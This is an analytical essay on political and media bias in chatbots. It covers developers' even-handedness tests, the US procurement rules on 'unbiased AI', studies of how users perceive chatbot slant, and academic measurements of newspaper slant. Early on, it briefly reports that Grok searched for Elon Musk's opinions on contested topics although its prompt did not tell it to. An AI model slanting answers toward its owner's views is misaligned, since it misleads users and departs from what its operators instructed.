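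xAI changed its mind several times that month. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the company told Grok on 11 July not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", then restored an earlier prompt four days later. On 8 July Grok had said that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it said there were only two. Prompt changes this fast support the case for caution about verdicts, because a few employees can alter what a chatbot tells everyone about a disputed subject.

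The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes a prompt that suited this kind of answer better. In it, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing "all parties and stakeholders" on contentious topics and warned that subjective media sources might be biased. But Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinion first, though nothing in the prompt told it to. In response, xAI added a line telling Grok to base its responses on its own independent analysis, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog.

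### How developers test for even-handedness

Even-handedness means treating requests from opposing political sides with equal depth, quality and willingness. Anthropic tests this by giving a model pairs of prompts, such as a request to defend the Democrats' approach to healthcare and a request to defend the Republicans'. The model gets a low score if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

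The 2025 test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts covered nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and requests to evaluate evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. The scores were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. The Claude, Grok and Llama models ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. A system prompt can noticeably affect the score, so the results are not fully comparable.

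Anthropic separately measured how often the models acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. A model can therefore be highly even-handed while giving mostly one-sided answers, as long as those answers are equally good for both sides. A chatbot could also score well on the test while giving verdicts, if it judged left-leaning and right-leaning outlets equally readily and in equal detail.

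Using Claude as the grader leaves the results open to doubt, especially when Claude is one of the models being graded. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The agreement between Claude and GPT-5 makes deliberate favouritism toward Claude unlikely, but the two models learned from much of the same text and could make the same mistakes about what counts as equal treatment.

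OpenAI's test varies the user's tone as well. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: liberal and emotionally charged, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative, and conservative and emotionally charged. A model then scores each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
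- expressing political opinions as its own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI's older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Mild prompts produced little bias, charged prompts produced more, and charged liberal prompts produced the most. A user who angrily accuses Fox News of brainwashing people might therefore get a more biased answer than one who makes the same accusation against CNN, though OpenAI didn't report results for questions about particular outlets.

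The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is less reassuring than it looks. If one response in a thousand were political, up to a tenth of the political ones could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

These scores describe models from 2025. The main addition in 2026 is a wider test from OpenAI, designed to measure how well models follow the whole rulebook (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). OpenAI reports that compliance has improved over time, partly because the test judges older models by newer rules. The test has only a few examples for each rule, so it can't assess political answers as closely as the 500 prompts do.

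Neither company's political test measures whether a verdict is accurate. One of OpenAI's mildly conservative prompts begins by asking why "the media" is so opposed to women having children young. A good answer would examine whether that is true. None of the five faults covers getting this wrong, so a model could politely confirm a false belief about the press or deny a true one and lose few points. OpenAI also excluded web search from the test, although a chatbot that searches may base its view of a newspaper on the pages it retrieves.

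Anthropic's method could also penalize accurate answers about outlets, because its grader checks whether the two responses offer evidence of similar strength. Suppose one user asks for evidence that the New York Times leans left and another asks for evidence that it leans right. Groseclose and Milyo's citation counts and Budak and colleagues' article ratings both support the first claim, and much less research supports the second, so a model that reported the research faithfully would give the first user a stronger case. To measure accuracy as well, a tester would need questions with known answers, such as which way an article leans when a balanced panel has rated it without seeing the publisher's name.

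### Truth-seeking and neutrality in US government contracts

The US government now requires the language models it buys to be both accurate and neutral. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. That December, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), with instructions for federal agencies on carrying out the order.

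Its first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

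New contracts for language models must include these principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply basic documents about each model and a way for users to report answers that break the rules. An agency can also ask for the results of bias tests, and Vought gives the example of testing with pairs of political prompts. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems or the chatbots that private citizens use, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

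Suppose a federal employee asks one of these models whether a newspaper is biased, and several sound measurements place its news pages somewhat to the left. Truth-seeking requires the model to report that finding and its uncertainty. A liberal employee might mistake the answer for a conservative talking point and report it as a breach of neutrality, and a conservative employee might likewise report an answer that places another outlet to the right. The hostile media effect makes such complaints likely even when the answer is accurate.

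On a close reading, the two principles don't conflict here. A finding isn't a dogma or a manipulation just because it pleases one party, and someone who asks whether a newspaper is biased has asked for a judgment. Enforcement is more likely to cause trouble. Vought tells agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Few people will report a model for saying that opinions differ, so a vendor who wants to keep the contract has a financial reason to prefer that answer, even when the evidence supports a clearer one.

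Officials may also have quarrels with the outlets. The Trump administration has accused NPR and PBS of left-wing propaganda, and a future Democratic administration could make a similar accusation against Fox News. Either administration could regard a favourable answer about an outlet it has accused as partisan.

The memorandum leaves much of the measuring to vendors. In the legal publication Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too weakly. *AI’s Political Architecture*, an essay by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, makes the more basic complaint that the administration's campaign against ideological bias in AI lacked guidance on how to define or measure that bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. Vought's mention of paired prompts helps with measurement, but a paired-prompt test would not show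 whether a model's description of a newspaper was true.

### How users perceive the answers

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions, on topics such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that participants compared answers head to head and judged their slant. They made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each.

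Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Participants saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with a perceived lean four times that of Google's. The perceived slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Participants saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, but the study was published before the prompt changes of July 2025.

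The most persuasive part of this result is that the parties agreed. Democrats mostly thought the models leaned toward their own side. If the hostile media effect explained the ratings, they should have thought the models leaned right.

Still, the questions were mostly about values. When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness" and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Participants reasonably saw that as left-leaning. A question about a newspaper's bias depends more on facts, and an accurate answer may sound partisan. Hall accepts that the answers users see as neutral may not be the correct ones. He and his co-authors plan to study questions where the facts are clear, and he suspects that people may see even a plain "I'll just tell you facts" tone as biased.

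The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often, and participants found them less biased, better and more trustworthy. The change was largest among Republicans. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to set out views without a verdict, but these findings are weak evidence that such answers inform people better, since a user may trust "this is a complex question" because it contains nothing to disagree with.

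### Neutrality as approval from both sides

Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes a stricter way to use public opinion, which he calls maximum equal approval. A researcher shows an answer to people on each side of a dispute and asks whether it fairly represents their view, among others. The best answer gets equal approval from every side, and as much of it as possible.

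Let *p*ᵢ(*a*) be the share of side *i* that approves of answer *a*. With two sides, the aim is to make *p*₁(*a*) as large as possible while keeping *p*₁(*a*) = *p*₂(*a*). Suppose 80% of conservatives and 20% of liberals approve of one answer about the New York Times, 45% of each group approve of a second, and 15% of each approve of a third. The second answer best meets this aim, because approval of the first is unequal and approval of the third is lower on both sides.

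Requiring strictly equal approval can rule out an answer that both sides prefer. If 60% of conservatives and 50% of liberals approved of a fourth answer, both groups would like it better than the second answer, but it would fail the test of equal percentages. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. By that standard the fourth answer wins, because at least half of each side approves. A developer would have to choose between the two versions.

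Stray takes his standard from Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe disputes so that all the major participants will agree that the text presents their views accurately. He rejects two simpler standards. A chatbot trained to have no effect on anyone's opinions would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind. Telling a chatbot to be objective isn't enough either, because true statements can mislead through omission and framing, as Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of newspapers also shows.

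The proposal can accommodate verdicts, because the survey asks people whether an answer includes their view, and they can say yes even if it concludes that the evidence favours someone else. Stray expects some of the best answers to be very persuasive. In practice, though, people may find it hard to separate fair treatment from agreement. Stray himself mentions the hostile media effect and suggests that on the most heated questions only 20% of each side might approve of even the best answer.

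Approval also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Stray argues that if the participants care about accuracy, they will reject answers that leave out important evidence. But people won't notice that evidence is missing unless they already know about it. If both sides believe the same falsehood about how a foreign country's press works, an answer that repeats it could win high and equal approval.

The method also depends on which groups count as sides. A researcher studying views of the New York Times might survey conservatives who think it is too liberal and liberals who think it is fair. An answer could then get a perfect score while ignoring people who think the paper defers too much to business and government. Stray wants to include every significant group, meaning any group whose position is held by many people or has serious consequences for many people. He concedes that deciding which groups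 qualify may be the hardest part, that surveys may only have room for three to five, and that someone could try to trick a model into treating a fringe opinion as common.

### Evasion, false balance and hidden verdicts

The simplest complaint about an answer without a verdict is that it's evasive. Someone who asks whether *Hannity* leans right and hears that "some viewers consider it conservative" has learned less than the chatbot could have told them. Dutta and colleagues' scores put the programme far to the right, and hardly anyone disputes its direction. OpenAI's rules against false neutrality and against withholding important information would both count against this answer. Defenders can reply that they mean the approach only for contested cases, such as the news pages of the Times. But the chatbot must then decide which cases are contested, so it still has to make some judgments about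 outlets.

In contested cases there is still a risk of false balance. OpenAI tries to prevent this by telling models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". With media bias, these two standards can conflict. The share of Americans who saw a liberal bias in election coverage more than tripled between 1988 and 1996, but Watts and colleagues found nothing in the tone of the coverage to explain the rise. A chatbot going by acceptance should have given the charge far more space in 1996, even though the evidence about tone gave it no reason to do so. A chatbot can avoid this conflict by reporting separately how many people hold a view and how good the evidence for it is. Once it has described the evidence for each view, though, most readers will be able to tell which view the evidence supports.

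A chatbot can also imply a verdict through the views it includes and how it describes them. If there are five good arguments that a newspaper leans left and five that it doesn't, it might present four of the first group and two of the second. It might write that "researchers found" a left-wing slant but that "critics allege" a right-wing one. Hall raises a related concern that neutral answers in general can reinforce the status quo. If a chatbot describes only the views of the two main parties, it presents whatever they agree on as undisputed.

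A hidden verdict is harder to correct than an open one. If a chatbot says that each of 50 outlets "probably" leans one way or the other, researchers can compare those statements with later measurements and see how often they were right. They can't score "People disagree about this newspaper" in the same way, because it is almost always true. They can check a selection of views by other means, such as Stray's survey or a count of the arguments on each side, but these show whether the selection was fair to the participants, not whether it left the user with a true belief.

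The argument from scale also applies to chatbots that withhold verdicts. If the evidence clearly shows that an outlet misleads its audience, and a chatbot tells millions of people that opinions differ, many of them will trust the outlet when they otherwise might not. Supporters of withholding verdicts can answer that a wrong verdict is worse, because people are more likely to keep looking if they hear that opinions differ. That is plausible, but fewer than half of the people who use chatbots for news say they often click through to the sources.

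The case for withholding a verdict is therefore stronger for the choice of baseline than for how the paper measures against it. A chatbot has no special authority to decide whether a newspaper should match the centre of Congress, the balance of the evidence or the views of its readers, so it can reasonably explain these baselines and let the user choose. Once the user has chosen one, which way the paper leans is mostly a factual question. If the user asks it and good measurements exist, a chatbot that answers only that people disagree is withholding information the user asked for.

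## Where measurements of slant agree and conflict

A user who has chosen a baseline still needs reliable measurements. Studies largely agree on the order of outlets, such as whether the New York Times is to the left of Fox News. They agree much less on how far apart the outlets are, and whether an outlet is left or right of centre depends on which centre the researcher picked.

### The order of outlets

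Groseclose and Milyo, who counted citations of policy groups between 1990 and 2004, scored eight of the news organisations whose 2013 articles Budak and colleagues had people rate. This table ranks the eight from left to right in each study:

| Outlet | Groseclose and Milyo | Budak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 1 | 7 |
| New York Times | 2 | 1 |
| Los Angeles Times | 3 | 2 |
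| Washington Post | 4 | 3 |
| USA Today | 5 | 6 |
| NBC | 6 | 5 |
| CNN | 7 | 4 |
| Fox News | 8 | 8 |

The outlets match only loosely across the two studies, because Groseclose and Milyo scored television programmes for NBC, CNN and Fox, while Budak and colleagues scored websites. Even so, without the Journal, both studies place the New York Times furthest left, followed by the Los Angeles Times and the Washington Post, and both place Fox furthest right. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones) is 0.86 for these seven outlets and 0.77 without Fox, so the agreement does not depend on one obviously conservative outlet. Including the Journal lowers the correlation for the full set of eight to 0.40.

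Newer evidence also supports a stable order of outlets. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, trained a language model on 3,033 articles that expert raters had scored. They used it to score about a million political articles that some 100 American outlets published in 2019. The average scores for each outlet had a correlation of 0.87 with an older index based on the politics of each outlet's audience. Text and audiences are very different kinds of evidence, so this agreement is more convincing than agreement between two counts of phrases.

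Outlets with similar measured slant can still switch order. When Budak and colleagues used only the last six months of their data, the Los Angeles Times moved to the left of the New York Times. Groseclose and Milyo describe their five most centrist outlets as in a "statistical dead heat". A chatbot can confidently say the New York Times is to the left of Fox News, but it should not rank CNN against USA Today.

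### The Wall Street Journal

Groseclose and Milyo gave the Wall Street Journal's news pages a score of 85.1, slightly to the left of the average Democrat in Congress (84.3), but Budak and colleagues placed the Journal to the right of every mainstream outlet in their sample except Fox News.

Groseclose and Milyo expected their result to surprise people and gave several reasons to believe it. One was a Pew poll in which 29% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans said they trusted the Journal. This is weak support, since people can trust a newspaper for its business coverage whatever its politics. Lott and Hassett's study of economic headlines is stronger support, because it ranked the Journal as the second most liberal of ten newspapers. Budak and colleagues add that an earlier measure based on audiences also put the Journal on the left. Since these two findings came from other methods, the result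 is not just a product of counting think tanks.

According to Nyhan, a spokesperson for Dow Jones, the Journal's publisher, objected that the sample covered only four months of 2002 and that the newsworthiness of different institutions varies over time. But Groseclose and Milyo used the same four months for the Washington Post, which scored 66.6, and the Washington Times, which scored 35.4. The period therefore did not make every paper look liberal, though something about early 2002 may have affected a business newspaper more than the others.

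Chance is also an unlikely explanation if the model is right. The Journal's standard error of 3.9 gives a 95% range of about 77 to 93, and the New York Times, at 73.7, is outside it. Groseclose and Milyo also ran 18 other versions of their model, and the Journal scored between 82 and 87 in all of them, so its score doesn't depend on fine details of the model. But every version used the same articles, so we don't know what another four months of articles would have produced.

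Whether a study includes opinion pieces explains at most part of the conflict. Groseclose and Milyo excluded them, while Budak and colleagues' main ranking includes them. But when Budak and colleagues ranked outlets on news reports alone, the order was about the same. Opinion pieces may matter more in Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase counts, which also put the Journal on the right. Groseclose suspects that their automated search included the Journal's editorials and columns by mistake. This is plausible, since Gentzkow and Shapiro's own check of seven phrases found that the search had included opinion pieces.

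Budak and colleagues had relatively few articles from the Journal, because they collected only articles that at least ten people in their panel had opened, and the Journal charges for access. Their sample averaged 4.6 political stories a day from the Journal, compared with 24.7 from the New York Times and 44.2 from Fox. They expected the sample to include the Journal's most popular articles anyway, but the articles their panel opened may differ from those that subscribers read.

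The Journal also changed owners between the two studies. Rupert Murdoch, whose company owned Fox News, bought it in August 2007. Archer and Clinton (2017), in *Changing Owners, Changing Content*, coded every front-page story and editorial in the Journal and the New York Times over 27 months. After the sale, politics took up much more of the Journal's front page relative to the Times, while the amount of politics in its editorials did not change. Archer and Clinton didn't measure which side the coverage favoured, so their study doesn't show that the news moved right. The sale also can't explain Gentzkow and Shapiro's result, because their data came from 2005.

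The conflict may come partly from what each team measured. If a reporter quotes the liberal Center on Budget and Policy Priorities in a story about a Democratic president's failures, Groseclose and Milyo would count the citation as liberal, but Budak's raters would probably score the article as unfavourable to Democrats. A newspaper with many such stories would be rated as left-leaning in one study and right-leaning in the other.

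Braghieri and colleagues might have settled the matter with newer data, but they left out the Journal because their software did not capture the full text of its articles. A chatbot can say that the Journal's opinion pages are conservative, but it should report that studies conflict on the slant of the paper's news pages.

### Six newspapers and three correlations

The Journal also complicates a defence in Groseclose's 2011 book *Left Turn*. Critics had argued that reporters and politicians cite policy groups for different reasons. Groseclose replied that such problems matter in theory but not in practice, because the scores he produced with Milyo agree with Gentzkow and Shapiro's.

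Nyhan checked this with the six newspapers that both teams had scored: the Journal, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the Washington Post, USA Today and the Washington Times. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.36. Groseclose had left out the Journal because of the suspected editorials, and without it the correlation rises to 0.94. If the Washington Times is left out instead, the correlation is −0.90.

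One newspaper can have this much influence because a correlation gives the most weight to values far from the average. In Groseclose and Milyo's scores, four of the papers lie between 63.4 and 73.7, while the Washington Times is at 35.4. Without the Journal, the Washington Times accounts for 75% of the variation among the remaining five papers, measured by squared distance from their average. As long as Gentzkow and Shapiro also place it well to the right of the others, the correlation will be high, even if the two teams rank the other four differently.

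The correlation of −0.90 mostly reflects a disagreement about one paper, the Journal. It does not show that the two methods generally rank newspapers in opposite orders. Groseclose and Milyo rate the Journal the most liberal of the five papers that remain after the Washington Times is removed, while Gentzkow and Shapiro put it on the right. The Journal accounts for 63% of the variation in Groseclose and Milyo's scores for those five papers.

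Six newspapers are too few to show how well the methods agree. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.36 from six cases is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.64 and 0.91. However, both methods place the Washington Times to the right of the four mainstream papers.

Even a reliable correlation of 0.94 would not rebut the critics' objection, because agreement about the order of newspapers is not evidence of where the centre is. If a preference for experts had made every newspaper look 15 points too liberal, subtracting 15 from each score would leave the correlation the same.

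### The size of the differences

Groseclose and Milyo write that their results show a "strong liberal bias", while Budak and colleagues conclude that major outlets are much more similar than people generally believe. The gap between the New York Times and Fox covers a very different share of the scale in each study:

- In Groseclose and Milyo's scores, the gap is 34 points out of 100, or half the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican in Congress.
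- In Braghieri and colleagues' scores, it is 0.88 points on a scale that effectively runs from −2.5 to 2.5, or about 18% of the scale.
- In Budak and colleagues' ratings, it is 0.16 points on a scale from −1 to 1, or 8% of the scale.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the ends of the scales mean different things. Many members of Congress score close to 0 or 100 because they vote consistently with one side. An article scores 1 on Budak's scale only if it is very positive about Republicans and very negative about Democrats, and few news reports are both.

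The studies also measure different things. Puglisi and Snyder (2015) distinguish studies that compare outlets with politicians, as Groseclose and Milyo's does, from studies of how much outlets cover different topics and in what tone. Budak's raters judged only how an article treated the two parties, while Braghieri's also considered its language, its position on the issue and which issues it emphasised. An article arguing for a higher minimum wage can score zero with Budak's raters but would probably count as left-leaning with Braghieri's. The larger gap in Braghieri's data may reflect this broader definition, but outlets may also have moved apart between 2013 and 2019, and the two studies are not enough to separate these explanations.

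The same newspaper's slant could fairly be described as both "strong" and "small". For example, a hypothetical paper publishes 100 political articles. Ninety are neutral and cite no policy groups, while the other ten cite mostly liberal groups and score −0.5 for tone. The average tone is −0.05, the same as the New York Times in Budak's study. A count of citations uses only those ten articles, so it could place the paper well to the left. Someone who reads the whole paper would mostly see neutral articles, and someone who wants to know which experts it relies on would find a clear pattern.

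Groseclose and Milyo report that every outlet except the Journal falls between the average Democrat and the average Republican, and they call the outlets "fairly centrist" relative to Congress. A chatbot that quotes "strong liberal bias" without this comparison makes the outlets sound more extreme than Groseclose and Milyo found.

Studies of election coverage usually report smaller leans. *Media bias in presidential elections* (D'Alessio and Allen, 2000) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 59 earlier studies of American presidential campaigns since 1948. D'Alessio and Allen looked for three kinds of bias: selecting stories from one party, giving one party more coverage, and making more favourable statements about one party. They found no significant bias in newspapers as an industry and virtually none in news magazines. They found small biases in the amount and tone of television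 network coverage, but considered them probably insubstantial.

This is good evidence against a large, consistent preference for one party's presidential candidates across the whole press, but not evidence that a particular newspaper is neutral. If half the papers favoured Democrats by ten points and half favoured Republicans by ten, the average would be zero. Weikert (2013) notes that coverage may similarly appear balanced only when researchers add up the ups and downs of a whole campaign.

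The results also bear on the argument that liberal reporters must produce liberal news. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, cites surveys in which the share of reporters who were Republicans fell from 26% in 1971 to 7% in 2013. It still concludes that studies of news content have found no consistent bias toward either party across many elections. But a newspaper can treat two candidates equally and cite mostly liberal experts on taxes, so D'Alessio and Allen's finding doesn't refute Groseclose and Milyo's.

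### Where the centre is

Groseclose and Milyo needed a number for the centre before they could say that 18 of 20 outlets lean left. They used the position of the average American voter, which they inferred from congressional voting records from 1995 to 1999.

"A Measure of Media Bias" makes two corrections because Congress does not represent voters evenly. Washington, D.C. has no voting members, so the paper adds an imaginary representative and two imaginary senators and gives them the most liberal scores of each year. It also weights senators by their states' populations, because small states have as many senators as large ones and their senators tended to vote more conservatively. With these corrections, the average score is 49.94 in the Senate and 50.18 in the House, and the midpoint is about 50.1.

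Groseclose and Milyo used averages instead of medians because few politicians stood in the middle. In 1999 only three of 100 senators scored between 33 and 67, so a few seats changing hands could have moved the median a long way. They also tried defining the centre as the estimated score of a legislator from a perfectly representative district, which gave 48.4, and using the Congresses of 1975 to 1994, a more liberal period, which gave 54.0. The same 18 outlets are left of centre by all of these definitions. The centre would have to be at about 65 for half of the outlets to fall on each side.

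Some of their other claims depend more on where the centre is placed. With the centre at 50.1, the New York Times is 23.6 points away, more than twice as far as Fox's *Special Report* at 10.4. With the centre at 54.0, the distances are 19.7 and 14.3. That change alone moves *Special Report* from the fifth most centrist outlet to the fifteenth.

All these centres are American. Groseclose and Milyo accept that many people would call Joe Lieberman, the senator whose speeches they liken to New York Times articles, centrist or even right-leaning by world standards. By those standards, nearly all the outlets they examined would be right of centre. They prefer an American centre because the outlets' audiences are mostly American and the popular debate is about American opinion. That choice is sensible when an American asks, but someone in Sweden who asks whether the New York Times is left-wing may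 need a different answer.

Other researchers avoid naming an unbiased point. Nyhan notes that Gentzkow and Shapiro say their index should not be read as a distance from "true" or "unbiased" reporting. Braghieri and colleagues call articles near the middle of their scale "moderate" but say that "moderate" doesn't mean unbiased. They gave 37% of articles a score of exactly zero and found that 75% of the rest leaned left. Budak and colleagues also found slightly more left-leaning than right-leaning news reports in most mainstream outlets.

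So several methods give some support for a modest average lean to the left of an American centre. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about the outlets' order, because an error that affects all outlets would change the average even if it left their order unchanged. For example, Braghieri's two expert raters both called themselves weakly liberal. However, the model's scores correlated strongly (0.83) on 512 articles with those of Ad Fontes Media, which uses politically balanced panels.

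Groseclose and Milyo argue that politicians accepted their placement of the political centre. In 2004, three of the four moderators of the presidential and vice-presidential debates came from the three outlets they rated most centrist. They reason that if their method made all outlets look too liberal, these three would be conservative, and John Kerry's campaign would not have agreed to the moderators. This is a good argument against a very large error but not against a moderate one. The three outlets scored about 56. If the true figure were 47, they would still be close to the centre, and a Democratic campaign would have little reason to object to their journalists.

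### Change over time

An error of about that size may exist. Gasper's *Shifting Ideologies?* (2011) reanalysed Groseclose and Milyo's data without the National Taxpayers Union, the policy group that members of Congress cited most often. Outlets' scores fell by nearly nine points on average, a finding quoted in Good Authority's *More on the Groseclose-Milyo Measure of Media Bias* (2011). The average outlet in Groseclose and Milyo's study scored 62.6, or 12.5 points from the study's centre, so a fall of nine points would remove most of its lean.

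Whether to leave the group out is debatable. It is conservative, and reporters cited it far less often than Congress did, which is the kind of difference the method is meant to detect. But Groseclose and Milyo counted statements in Congress that a group supported a bill, and legislators may list supporters much more often than reporters do. If that explains the gap, the gap reflects the two jobs rather than political differences. Either way, a conclusion about the whole American press should not depend so heavily on one lobbying group.

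Gasper also divided the data into overlapping four-year periods. The outlets appeared liberal in the early 1990s, but all of them later appeared more moderate or conservative, and Gasper concludes that they were conservative by the start of the next decade. Such a shift might leave the order of the outlets unchanged, but it would make it wrong to keep describing them as "left of centre".

The outlets may really have moved right. Nyhan suggests another explanation, that a change in the political agenda or in who holds power can affect reporters' and politicians' citations differently. Groseclose and Milyo's score for CBS Evening News covers 1990 to 2003, so it averages over most of the period in which Gasper found the change.

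The centre also moves. In the 1994 elections, Republicans gained 52 seats in the House and eight in the Senate. Groseclose and Milyo treat this as the start of a new political era and put the centre at 54.0 before it and 50.1 after. A newspaper that stayed at 52 throughout would have gone from slightly conservative to slightly liberal. As Nyhan observes, newspapers would have to adjust their citations after major elections to remain "unbiased" by this standard.

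### Variation between articles

An outlet's average slant is also a weaker guide to the slant of a particular article than many people would expect. Braghieri and colleagues separated differences between outlets from differences among articles in the same outlet. They used human ratings for this step so that the language model's errors could not affect it.

Raters' errors also make articles in the same outlet look more varied than they are. Two raters scored each article, so Braghieri and colleagues could estimate the size of those errors. If an article's true slant is *s* and the raters' errors are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the scores are *s* + *e*₁ and *s* + *e*₂. When the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true slant, the covariance of the two scores, a measure of how much they rise and fall together, equals the variance of *s*. The researchers found that 30% of that variance was between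 outlets and 70% was within them.

Guessing each article's slant from its outlet's average, rather than the overall average, reduces the typical error by only about 16% (1 − √0.7). At both the New York Times and Fox News, at least half the articles were neutral or leaned against the outlet's usual direction.

Much of the variation comes from the type of article. Among opinion pieces, 43% scored at least 2 points from zero, compared with 2% of other articles. The figure was 17% for national news and about 3% for local and international news. A user who asks about a report on a city council meeting will learn little from the newspaper's overall score.

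Two regular readers of the same outlet can also read articles with different slants. On Facebook, the New York Times articles that conservatives clicked on were, on average, 0.22 points to the right of those that liberals clicked on. For the New York Post, the difference was 0.69 points, nearly as large as the gap between the average New York Times article and the average Fox article. People who disagree about the Post's slant may each be accurately describing what they read there.

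### Bias off the left-right scale

All of these scores place outlets somewhere between left and right, so they can miss other kinds of bias. An outlet that is equally harsh on both parties scores zero on Budak's scale. Patterson (2020) writes that Barack Obama in 2008 was the only presidential nominee since 1984 whose coverage was substantially more positive than negative. The share of nominees' coverage that was negative was 19 percentage points higher in the six campaigns before 2020 than in the six before those. If reporters make candidates of both parties look worse than the facts justify, their coverage is distorted, even though neither party gains an advantage.

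An outlet's slant on economic class can also differ from its slant on party. *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn* notes that 55 of 57 staff at the online magazine Slate supported Obama in 2008, yet a Slate writer later discussed how "we" might overcome workers' resentment of wage cuts, as if readers were employers. This is a single anecdote, as the paper acknowledges, but it illustrates the paper's wider claim that large news organisations tend to take the viewpoint of employers and richer people. A newspaper could do this while favouring Democrats on abortion and gun control, and a single slant score would hide the difference.

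Some critics on the left argue that advertisers push the news toward business interests. Groseclose and Milyo consider their results evidence against this, because they found most outlets to the left of the average voter. They also cite the economist Daniel Sutter, who argues that an advertiser has a strong incentive to press for favourable coverage of its own products but little incentive to do so for business in general, since it would receive only a tiny fraction of the benefits. Sutter's argument weakens the claim that advertisers make coverage more pro-business overall, but it supports the narrower claim that they influence coverage of themselves. A newspaper might go easy on a car company that advertises in it while covering tax policy from the left, and no score in these studies would reveal this. Owners' interests can have a similar effect. Archer and Clinton cite research showing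 that media owners with a stake in the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision on campaign spending covered it in ways that benefited them.

Bias toward the government is especially hard to detect when outlets are scored against Congress. Groseclose and Milyo found that two partly government-funded programmes, NPR's *Morning Edition* and PBS *NewsHour*, had a slightly less liberal average score (61.0) than private outlets (62.8). This counts slightly against the idea that public funding makes news more liberal, though two programmes are a very small sample. The scores cannot show whether the programmes are independent of the government. Groseclose and Milyo mention a theory that government-owned media help the politicians in office, which would place the media's slant near the middle of those politicians' views. Such a broadcaster could score close to the centre of Congress and look unbiased.

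The same is true of national bias. A newspaper that repeats both parties' mistaken belief about a foreign war can match the centre of Congress, and raters who share the belief might call its articles moderate. To find the error, a researcher would have to compare the coverage with evidence about the war, or at least with reporting from countries where people do not share the belief.

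## Whether chatbots weigh evidence or repeat reputation

A chatbot may have learned about all these measurements and still answer from an outlet's reputation. To investigate this, researchers have given language models an outlet's name or web address, asked for a rating, and compared it with experts' and voters' ratings. In most of these audits, the researchers asked about credibility rather than slant, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a chatbot would answer "Is the New York Times biased?"

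### Ratings from a web address

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2025) gave nine models the addresses of 7,523 news websites. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Meta and included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all from 2024. The researchers asked each model to rate a site's credibility from 0 to 1, to answer −1 if it did not know the site, and to explain the rating briefly. The prompt included no articles, and the models could not search the web.

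The models' ratings agreed closely with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Their average correlation with expert scores, which Lin and colleagues combined from six sets of ratings, was only 0.50. GPT-4o's ratings were closest to the experts', at 0.55. Those of the older GPT-3.5 correlated at 0.50, so newer models had brought little improvement.

Together, these figures suggest that the models share something the experts don't. If two models had nothing in common except what the experts also see, the correlation between them would be about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, far below 0.79. This also means that asking several chatbots helps very little. The average rating of *n* such models would have a correlation with the experts of about

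0.50 / √(0.79 + 0.21/*n*)

which is 0.55 for nine models and never rises above 0.56. Someone who gets the same answer from ChatGPT and Gemini has not heard two independent opinions.

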